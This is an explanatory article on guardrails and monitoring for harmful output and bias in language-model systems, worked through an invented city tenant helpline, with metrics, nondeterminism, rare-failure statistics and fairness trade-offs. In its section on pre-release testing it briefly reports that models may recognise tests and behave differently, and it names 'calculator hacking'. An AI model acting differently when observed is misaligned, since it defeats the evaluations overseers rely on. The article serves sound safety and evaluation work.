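# Guardrails and monitoring for bias and harmful output in systems built on large language models

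## LLM-driven systems, their harms and their controls

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Companies and public bodies now build these models into chat assistants, search tools and case-handling software. An LLM-driven system is a product or service, including its surrounding software, in which an LLM writes the output or makes or shapes a decision. Such a system can run without a technical fault and still give dangerous advice or treat one group of people worse than another. Guardrails and monitoring are the main controls that operators can add against these failures. A guardrail checks a single request, reply or action before it takes effect, while monitoring measures the system's behaviour across many cases once people are using it.

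The model is only one component of an LLM-driven system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Different organisations may build the model and the system, as when one company designs a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The organisation that puts the finished system into use is the deployer.

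### A helpline for tenants

Suppose a city owns several thousand flats and runs a helpline assistant for its tenants. The assistant answers questions in free text, at any hour, about rent, repairs and safety at home. It also ranks repair requests by urgency so the repairs team knows which flat to visit first.

The city is invented, but both parts of its assistant have real counterparts. Landlords already use AI chatbots to deal with tenants, as Bisaha reported in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (2026). New York City's chatbot for business owners answered some questions on housing policy wrongly, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a chatbot on a local authority's website as an example of a tool that may need a public record. The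 ranking has a counterpart in Government Transformation's *AI enables early response to damp and mould risk at Wolverhampton Homes*, which describes an English housing body whose software moves households up the repair list when their risk from damp rises. That software uses a predictive model rather than a language model, but it makes the same kind of decision.

One winter evening a tenant writes to the helpline that the boiler has stopped again, the alarm in the hall keeps beeping and there is a baby in the flat. Before the model receives the message, the surrounding software builds it into a longer text called the prompt. *AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance on generative AI, lists system prompts, safeguards, conversation history and case-specific data among the parts that a working product's prompt has besides the user's question. The helpline's prompt begins with the system prompt,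 a set of standing instructions that the tenant never sees. In it, the city tells the model to keep to housing matters, be brief and give out the gas emergency number if anyone mentions a smell of gas.

The software next searches the city's manuals for passages that resemble the tenant's message and adds the closest ones to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For this message, it finds a page on resetting boilers and another on alarms with a low battery. It then adds the tenant's record, with name, address and earlier repairs, and puts the new message at the end.

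The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), written P(next token | all the text so far). The software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Because each token is drawn at random and changes the probabilities of those after it, two tenants who send the same message may get different replies, and so may one tenant who sends it twice.

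The urgency ranking uses the same mechanism. Jurafsky and Martin show that a language model can classify text by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as completions of a sentence such as "The sentiment of this review is". The helpline does the equivalent with a scale from 1 to 5. The tenant's name, like anything else in the prompt, can shift the probabilities of a 2 or a 4.

The output is a reply and a score. The surrounding software sends the reply to the tenant's phone and uses the score to place a job in the repair queue. A bad output has no effect on tenants until the software acts on it.

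### Ordinary software controls

The helpline is software, and the city's engineers can protect it as they would protect a website for paying rent. The established controls, with what each of them catches, are:

- Specifications: the team writes down what the software must do, which exposes gaps and contradictions before anyone builds on them.
- Tests: engineers run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, which catches broken functions, such as a repair job filed under the wrong address.
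- Input validation: the software rejects data of the wrong form, such as an empty message or a flat number that does not exist.
- Access rights: limits on what each user and each program may read or change keep a tenant out of a neighbour's file, and keep the assistant from cancelling a tenancy.
- Change review: a second engineer reads every change before release and catches mistakes that its author missed.
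- Staged release: a new version goes to a small share of tenants first, so that a fault shows before it reaches everyone.
- Rollback: engineers return the system to its last good version, which detects nothing but cuts the damage short.
- Uptime and error alerts: an automatic message calls an engineer when the service stops, slows down or begins to fail.

Packt's *Applying monitoring principles in SRE*, a text on keeping large services reliable, reduces the last item to four signals: latency (response time), traffic, errors and saturation (how much of the system's maximum load is in use). All four can be normal even when the assistant gives terrible advice.

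These controls remain necessary. Access rights in particular limit the damage the assistant can do, whatever text the model produces. But software teams developed these controls for programs whose correct behaviour can be specified in advance, and nobody can specify the correct reply to every message a tenant might send. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace automated software monitoring to the DevOps movement of the 2000s and judge that its tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

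### Harmful output and bias

Suppose the assistant tells the tenant with the dead boiler that a beeping alarm usually has a low battery, and advises taking the battery out and waiting for an engineer in the morning. The reply is polite and follows a real page of the city's manual, but it may be lethal. A faulty boiler and a sounding alarm together can mean carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can kill people in their sleep. The reply is a harmful output, meaning a single output that breaks a stated policy on harm. A person who knows about boilers can recognise the harm from this one reply and the message that prompted it.

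The policy is the written rules that define what counts as harmful for a given product, and general-purpose rules may not fit that product. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a broad policy for judging users' messages, which the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests of guardrail software. The policy covers violence, weapons, crime, drugs, self-harm, sexual exploitation, hate, hacking and the exposure of private information. It exempts a "benign mention" of a sensitive topic, for example in news, fiction or prevention, and gives sample messages for both verdicts. It has no entry for unsafe household advice, so the city would have to add one, perhaps a rule that no reply may tell a tenant to disable a safety device, work on gas or mains wiring, or stay indoors while an alarm is sounding. Without such a rule, a check could apply the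 policy perfectly and still let the battery advice through.

Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats or describes groups of people. Some differences are justified, because the purpose of a ranking is to treat requests differently. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, separates the "desired bias" that a system needs for its purpose from unwanted bias. The helpline should put a burst pipe ahead of a dripping tap, and a fault in a flat with a newborn ahead of the same fault in an empty one, but it should not rank requests by surname.

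A model that scores repair requests could be biased against some tenants without the repairs team noticing. For example, a city might handle 2,000 reports of broken heating over a winter, with tenants whose names are common in one immigrant community waiting 3.4 days on average and everyone else waiting 2.6. Any single file looks reasonable. The model scored the fault a 3, an experienced housing officer might have given it a 3 or a 4, and an engineer came within the week. The pattern appears only when someone compares waiting times across many files by tenants' names. The tenants who waited longer may live in newer buildings with milder faults, so the city has to compare cases with similar buildings and faults before it can attribute the gap to bias.

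Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. According to ISO/IEC, it can come from flaws in a system's design, the prejudices of the people involved or the training data. Training data matter especially for language models. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with men, and that such associations can lead to unfair treatment. The University of Warwick's *Project briefing AI in LA triage services* describes research into whether AI triage (sorting requests by need) has such effects in British council services, including housing. The project looks for disparities between groups that equality law protects.

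Bias and harmful output can overlap. A reply that insults a tenant's ethnic group is a harmful output in its own right, and people can recognize it without statistics. If the assistant gives dangerous advice more often to people who write in Somali than to people who write in English, each dangerous reply is a harmful output, and the difference in frequency is bias.

### Guardrails, monitoring and safety training

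A guardrail is a check outside the main model's training that acts on a request, an output or an action before it takes effect. On the helpline, a guardrail could examine the draft reply about the battery, match it to the rule on safety devices, and instead send the tenant a fixed text telling them to leave the flat and call the gas emergency line. The check may be a list of rules, a person who approves messages, or a guard model, which is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats guardrails on text and limits on what the software may do as complementary layers. The helpline needs both, since a harmless-sounding reply can accompany a wrongly closed repair job.

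Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use, to find failures and changes that a single check would miss. The city might have staff read a random sample of replies each week, or compare waiting times between groups of tenants each month. Both require records of the model's inputs and outputs. Uptime alerts are also a limited form of monitoring. Rao and colleagues call this operational monitoring and distinguish it from functionality monitoring, which measures whether the system still works as intended.

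The two controls differ in when they act and how many cases they cover. The guardrail can stop the bad advice before it reaches the tenant, but it checks one item at a time, so it does not catch a slightly low urgency score for one broken boiler. Monitoring can reveal the 0.8-day gap in waiting times, but only after hundreds of people have waited in cold flats.

Safety training changes the model itself. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and developers adjust its internal numbers, or weights, to make outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards of this sort as "baked into the model parameters". They make a dangerous reply less likely on every request but don't rule it out, because the software still draws each reply from a set of probabilities. A deployer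 that rents its model depends largely on the model's developer for this training. A guardrail, by contrast, is a layer around the model and doesn't require retraining it, as *SEALGuard* (2025), a paper on guardrails for Southeast Asian languages, notes. Some authors also apply the word "guardrails" to safety training, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) does.

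### Measuring how well a check works

In a hypothetical test, the city runs a guardrail over 1,000 messages that the assistant has drafted, and housing officers then read all of them and decide which ones break the policy. The figures are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, they include more harmful messages than any city would tolerate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
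| Flagged by the check | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Let through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the check catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Some testers, including Artificial Analysis, instead report specificity, the share of harmless items that are not flagged, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flags are therefore false, even though the check wrongly flags only 5% of harmless items.

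Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the check:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 2 messages in 1,000 were harmful, the same check with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 3%. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is of little help when so few messages are harmful. The check in the table has an accuracy of 94.7%, while a check that never flagged anything would score 98% on the same messages. Testers often quote F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is 0.38 for the check in the table and zero for a check that catches nothing.

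Most automatic checks give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. If the city raises the threshold, the check might flag only 15 messages, 10 of them harmful. Precision rises to 67% and the false-positive rate falls to 0.5%, but recall falls to 50%, so ten harmful messages reach tenants instead of four. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect and leads to over-refusal, which is the blocking or declining of harmless requests. For example, a tenant who asks how to test an alarm gets a telephone number instead of an answer. Artificial Analysis advises favouring recall where a single miss may be unacceptable, as in clinical tools, and specificity where users mainly need uninterrupted service, as in consumer chat. The helpline receives both kinds of message, so the city could reasonably set a lower threshold for messages about gas than for messages about rent.

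The city can also calculate each figure separately for different groups of tenants. If the guardrail blocks 4% of harmless replies to people who write in standard English and 12% of those to people who write in a dialect, it is a source of bias that the overall rate of 5% does not show.

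## Theoretical reasons why ordinary software controls fall short

Ordinary software controls assume that a program is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", as Butler and Finelli wrote at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers run the program on a series of inputs until it fails, find the cause, repair it and start again with new inputs. This method can work very well. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth.

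This method would protect the helpline's tenants only if the city had a specification of good replies and a way to tell right replies from wrong ones. The same message would have to produce the same reply every time, and the test messages would have to resemble those tenants send later. Each fault would also need a place in the code where an engineer could repair it. A website for paying rent comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but the helpline assistant meets none of them fully.

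### Specifications and test oracles

Developers can specify that a payment of 640 on the rent website lowers the tenant's balance by 640, but they have no comparable rule that defines the right answer to a message about a dead boiler, a beeping alarm and a baby. The city can write a policy, but people have to interpret its terms. For example, many alarms have a button that silences them for a few minutes, and two housing officers could disagree on whether advising a tenant to press it breaks the rule against disabling a safety device.

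A test also needs a way to decide whether a result is correct, which software engineers call the test oracle. Mughal (2026) writes in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of the subject, that "a test is only as good as its oracle." For the rent website, the oracle is a subtraction. Many other systems have no easy oracle, and the only way to check an output is to redo the system's work, by hand or by laborious judgement. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) defines the oracle problem this way, following a 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues. On the helpline, someone who knows about boilers has to read each test reply. Butler and Finelli noted the same difficulty in their own field, where judging an answer often takes much longer than computing it.

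The city could ask a language model to write the tests, but the expected results in such tests tend to record what a program already does instead of what it should do, according to work by Konstantinou and colleagues reviewed in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). If the assistant already tells tenants to take the battery out, a test derived from its behaviour would mark that advice as correct. The tests can still reveal when a new version behaves differently from the old one. Konstantinou and colleagues also found that they had a higher potential for detecting faults than tests from EvoSuite, an older automatic test generator.

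An engineer can change one digit of the gas emergency number in a correct reply and know, without reading further, that the result is wrong. This gives the city reliable test cases for a guardrail, but only for errors that a mechanical edit can create. Mistaking a carbon monoxide alarm for a flat battery is an error of judgement, and no simple edit covers all the ways of making it.

### Repeatability and the effect of wording

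Because the software draws each token at random, a message that received a safe reply in testing may receive a dangerous one later. Rao and colleagues count this variation among the reasons for measuring systems after release. An engineer might object that the randomness is optional. It depends on a setting called temperature, written T. The model gives each possible token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

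P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible tokens. With only two possible tokens, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply.

Setting a language model's temperature to zero should make it give the same answer to the same question every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New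 York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences came from rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A tenant's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Software that kept the order constant made all 1,000 answers identical, but it ran more slowly. In a separate trial with a smaller model, it increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42.

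*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can redirect a long chain of steps. A city that rents its model has no control over this hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows the problem in GPT-4.1, whose token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of identical requests, each containing only the letter "x".

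If the provider solved all this and guaranteed identical replies to identical prompts, engineers could replay any reply that a tenant complained about, which would make investigations easier. But their tests would still cover only the exact messages they had tried, and tenants word the same problem in different ways.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested how much a question's wording affects the answers of 13 models when the random draw is switched off. They took factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks, had a model reword them, and discarded rewordings that failed two automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them asked the same thing. Average accuracy typically moved by 5 percentage points or less, but for up to 23% of questions, the verdict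 on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across the rewordings. For example, GPT-3.5 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy on one set of factual questions, while its verdict changed on 21.8% of them.

None of the 13 models is newer than GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3, so current models may be steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides some evidence for that. The study reworded 262 questions that set a living creature against an object, such as a dog in a raincoat and an unframed watercolour when rain begins. It found no reliable change in how often four models put the creature first, though it does not extend the result to all rewording. It also compared only overall rates, which Faghih and colleagues found can stay nearly constant while answers to individual questions change, and a tenant depends on the answer to one question.

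### Tests and later use

Test messages may also differ from what tenants will write. If the city tests the assistant in August with messages its own staff wrote, the tests will include few messages like those a frightened tenant might type in a second language during a January power cut.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses of the usual tests at OpenAI and elsewhere. The tests may cover too few kinds of use, testers often choose prompts because they are difficult, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. For a more realistic test, the OpenAI team took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then measured how often the new model misbehaved and used that rate to forecast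 how often it would do so after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The method was best at predicting the direction of change. For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time in the categories that could be compared. Predictions from OpenAI's set of deliberately hard prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The method's forecasts of exact rates were weaker, and for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous release. The worst forecast was for a behaviour the team calls calculator hacking. The team predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as the tools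 available to the model, so better engineering might reduce it.

The helpline has no conversations to replay before its first winter. After that, the city could use the method for each new version, as long as tenants had agreed to have their messages used this way and the software removed their names.

### Faults without a location

When the rent website subtracts a payment twice, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and show that the error is gone. Some faults in the helpline can be fixed the same way. If the manual's page on low batteries doesn't mention carbon monoxide, the city can add a warning, and every prompt that includes the page will then contain that warning.

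If the bad advice comes from the model itself, there is usually no such line to correct. The model computes its reply from billions of weights, which it also uses for replies about rent and mould. The city could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model never to advise removing an alarm's battery. This would make the dangerous reply less likely without ruling it out. The sentence would also be in the prompt for every message, so the model might refuse to help a tenant replace a flat battery. The city would have to repeat its tests to learn what else had changed.

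Change review has the same difficulty. A second engineer can read the new sentence and catch a wrong telephone number or a contradiction with another instruction, but cannot predict from reading it how thousands of replies will change. Harmful changes have passed both tests and reviewers in real products.

### The statistics of rare failures

Even with a perfect oracle and realistic messages, a clean test record proves less than it may seem to. Suppose each reply has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability of n harmless replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

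(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. They credit it to Hanley and give it for n above 30. For a helpline that answers 200,000 messages a year, the bound works out as follows:

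| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful replies a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If an expert needs a minute to judge each reply, judging them all would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person.

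The calculation also assumes conditions the city would struggle to meet. The test messages must be independent draws from real use, so a thousand rewordings of one boiler question count for much less than a thousand separate messages. The judge must also recognise every harmful reply. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The result applies only to the version the city tested, so the city would have to test again after changing the model or system prompt.

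Large providers face the same arithmetic at a greater scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in use answer billions a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) explains why small differences in test scores matter by comparing two systems over a million requests. A system that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times, while one that is right 99.999% of the time fails ten times.

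Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, estimate the probability that each test request would produce the bad behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line showing how the most extreme values grow with the number of requests, and extend it to the number expected in use. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* instead concentrates the tests on inputs likely to cause failures and corrects for this choice in the final estimate. Both methods need far fewer tests than plain sampling, but they add assumptions about which requests will arrive. The method of Jones and colleagues also assumes a pattern in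 how the extreme values grow. Replaying real conversations still leaves rare behaviour hard to measure. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Williams and colleagues acknowledge that direct measurement has limited resolution when behaviour is sufficiently rare.

Systems that act in several steps raise a further problem, because a failed attempt may leave some progress behind. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers have an AI agent try each step ten times from a prepared starting point, and it never succeeds. The paper then calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 tests support up to 169 attempts at individual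 steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same tests support only ten. Both figures assume that no step is easier in real use than in testing, which the tests do not check.

### Why bias escapes checks on single outputs

Testing for harmful output is difficult because failures are rare and hard to recognise. Bias can be common and still pass every check on an individual output. Suppose an urgency score of 3 or 4 is reasonable for a certain boiler fault. A model could give a 4 to 60% of tenants in one community and 40% in another, although their faults and homes are alike, and every score would still be within the acceptable range.

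A stricter check on single scores cannot fix this bias, because the bias is a difference between two rates and cannot be seen in a single output. Rejecting every 3 would remove a score that is often right. Rejecting a 3 only for tenants of the disadvantaged community would itself treat people differently by group, and someone would first have to compare many cases to discover that the correction was needed.

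Smaller differences take more cases to detect. Under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the city would need about 95 comparable requests from each community to detect the gap between 60% and 40%, and about 1,560 from each to detect a gap between 50% and 45%. A small city may not receive that many reports of one kind of fault even over several winters.

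### The conflict between fairness measures

Once the city has enough cases, it still has to decide what equal treatment means. The best-known dispute over this involved COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings are compatible, because a tool with equally reliable ratings must have unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

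The proof applies to each group separately. Let p be the group's base rate, here the share of its repair reports that are truly urgent. FPR is the false-positive rate, TPR (true-positive rate) is recall, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision. A flag now means that the model has marked a report as urgent.

Correctly marked reports make up p × TPR of all the group's reports, and wrongly marked ones (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of precision, the wrongly marked reports equal the correctly marked ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

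FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, the equation implies that their false-positive rates differ. Suppose one community lives mostly in old buildings and half of its repair reports are urgent, while another lives mostly in newer buildings and a fifth of its reports are urgent. The model's precision and recall are both 0.8 for each community.

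| | Older buildings | Newer buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Repair reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly urgent | 500 | 200 |
| Urgent and marked urgent | 400 | 160 |
| Not urgent but marked urgent | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A tenant with a minor fault is four times as likely to be moved ahead in the repairs queue in the older buildings as in the newer ones. The city could instead require a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both communities. Precision would then be 89% in the older buildings and 67% in the newer ones, so the repairs team would have reason to trust urgent marks from the newer buildings less.

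Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance of urgency in every group, truly urgent cases receive the same average score in every group, and so do non-urgent cases. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those special cases nearly does. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the model with housing officers would not remove the conflict.

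Someone must therefore choose which equality matters, and that choice doesn't follow from either theorem. For the helpline, there is a strong case for prioritizing equal recall, because a missed urgent fault can leave a family in danger, while a false alarm mostly wastes an engineer's time. False positives matter more for a guardrail that blocks messages, since each one denies somebody an answer. The base rates also need scrutiny, because if officers used to record one community's faults as less serious than they were, a comparison that relies on those records will repeat that bias.

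### Old problems and new ones

Much of this difficulty is older than language models. False positives, changing inputs and conflicts between fairness measures affect any system that classifies imperfectly, including COMPAS, which is not a language model. Spam filters and credit-scoring models have made mistakes of this kind for decades, and companies run them successfully. The difficulty of proving that failures are rare also predates the AI era. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, Butler and Finelli calculated that a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure.

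Unlike earlier automated systems, the helpline can produce any text, and its errors are harder to discover. A spam filter has two possible outputs, and users correct it by moving messages between folders. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. But a tenant who follows the helpline's bad advice without coming to harm may never report it. The helpline also receives a wider range of questions. A credit model processes credit applications, while a tenant can ask the helpline about a rash, a violent partner or a court letter, and the model will usually answer each.

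Ownership has also changed, though less sharply, because courts already bought COMPAS from a company and many lenders buy their scores. But a deployer that rents a language model may depend on its provider for every answer, and the provider can change the model or the hardware it runs on between messages.

These differences matter less for the helpline's urgency ranking than for its free-text replies. The ranking has five possible outputs, and an engineer's visit later shows how serious the fault was, so the methods that lenders use to check credit scores carry over fairly well. They carry over less well to the replies, which have no fixed set of outputs and no later outcome to check them against.

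### Where ordinary controls remain sufficient

Access rights work as well on the helpline as anywhere else, because they don't depend on what the model will write. The same is true of a format check that rejects any urgency score other than a whole number from 1 to 5, a spending limit that caps the emergency visits the assistant can order each day, and a block on actions such as closing a repair job before an engineer has visited.

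Change review and rollback are also still useful, but limited. Review ensures that nobody changes the system prompt alone and without a record, even if the reviewer cannot foresee every effect. Rollback restores the previous prompt within minutes, but it can restore the previous model only while the provider still offers it.

What the access, format and spending controls have in common suggests a practical test. An ordinary control suffices when the city can state the forbidden event exactly and a rule can check for it on one item. Applied to the helpline, the test gives these results:

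| Forbidden event | Can the city state it exactly? | Can a rule check one item? | What the city needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens another tenant's file | Yes | Yes | Access rights |
| The urgency score is 7 | Yes | Yes | A format check |
| A reply contains a telephone number that is not on the city's list | Yes | Yes | A comparison with the list |
| A reply tells a tenant to disable an alarm | No, the possible wordings are endless | No, someone or something must judge the meaning | A guardrail that judges meaning |
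| One community waits longer for comparable repairs | Yes, once the city has chosen a measure | No, it takes many cases | Monitoring |

Guardrails that judge meaning also have theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no filter running much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful requests from innocent ones.

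The city can sometimes redesign the service so that a rule is enough. For example, the software could answer all messages containing "gas", "alarm" or "carbon monoxide" with a fixed text that a gas engineer has approved, instead of passing them to the model. The rule would work as written, but it would also send the fixed text to a tenant asking about a burglar alarm, and it would miss a tenant who writes that the white thing on the ceiling won't stop chirping.

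## How guardrails are built

Fixed rules cannot cover every wording, so the city also needs checks based on meaning. It has to decide where in the helpline to put them, what to do when one flags something, and how much extra computing and waiting time to allow.

### Where a check can sit

The software can check the message about the dead boiler, the beeping alarm and the baby at five points. The first is before the model receives the message. Artificial Analysis notes that blocking a message here saves the cost of running the main model, and that the software can often hide the delay by running the check and the model at the same time. A check for dangerous requests would let the boiler message through because it is harmless, so a check at this point helps the tenant only if the city designs it to recognise emergencies as well as abuse.

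The software then searches the city's manuals, and a check can examine the passages it finds. The check might remove a page about an alarm that the city no longer installs, or allow the page on low batteries into a prompt only if the page on carbon monoxide is also included. The city can do most of this work in advance, once per page instead of once per message.

A check can read the reply every few words as the model writes it, and stop it partway. A check can also read the complete draft together with the tenant's message. An innocent message can lead to a harmful reply, so checking the draft is the city's best chance of catching the battery advice. According to Artificial Analysis, one guard model can score a message and its reply in a single call, so checking both need not double the cost.

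The last point comes just before the software acts, in this case by filing a repair job with an urgency of 3. A fixed rule could raise the urgency to 5 for every job that combines a boiler fault with a sounding alarm. Other actions need a judgement about which rules apply. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that picks the relevant policy from a tree the operator can edit, then judges the case under that policy. Both steps together take 240 milliseconds on average, and the judgement alone takes 58.

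All these checks judge one item, or at most one conversation, so they can catch an insult but not an unequal ranking.

### What the software does with a flag

The software can respond to a flag in six ways: block the item, rewrite it, ask again, send it to a stronger check, hand it to a person, or only log it. The last three work much the same at every point in the process, but the first three vary.

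| Point | Block | Rewrite | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's message | Send a fixed emergency text and skip the model | Remove a bank card number | Ask the tenant what kind of alarm it is |
| Retrieved passages | Leave the page out | Cut an outdated paragraph | Search with different words |
| Reply in progress | Stop the reply | Replace the rest with a fixed text | Start the reply afresh |
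| Finished reply | Send a fixed text instead | Delete the unsafe sentence | Have the model write another reply |
| Action | Refuse to close the repair job | Raise the urgency score | Ask the tenant to confirm that an engineer came |

Asking the model again works because the software draws each reply at random, but unlimited retries can let more harmful replies through. For example, a model might answer a particular message with harmful advice half the time, and the check might catch 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A harmful first reply would then pass the check in 10% of cases. If the software keeps asking until a reply passes, the user receives a harmful one in about 17% of cases, because every retry gives the check another chance to miss one. Allowing only one retry, then sending a fixed message if that reply is also flagged, limits the figure to about 14%.

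Human review takes staff. With 200,000 messages a year and a false-positive rate of 5%, the helpline's officers would have to read about 27 harmless drafts a day, some in the middle of the night. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models should only assist or supplement human moderation decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for them, and that people should be able to contest the result. A helpline that answers at any hour cannot have an officer approve every block, but it can give tenants a number to call when a draft is blocked.

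### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

A fixed rule compares text with a pattern, such as a word, the format of a card number or a list of approved telephone numbers. It takes almost no computing power and gives the same result every time, and an engineer can explain any decision by pointing to the rule. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that rules handle keyword matches and similar fixed conditions well but struggle with satire, coded language and borderline cases. On the helpline, a rule against the word "battery" would block the lethal advice, but also every useful reply about thermostat or doorbell batteries.

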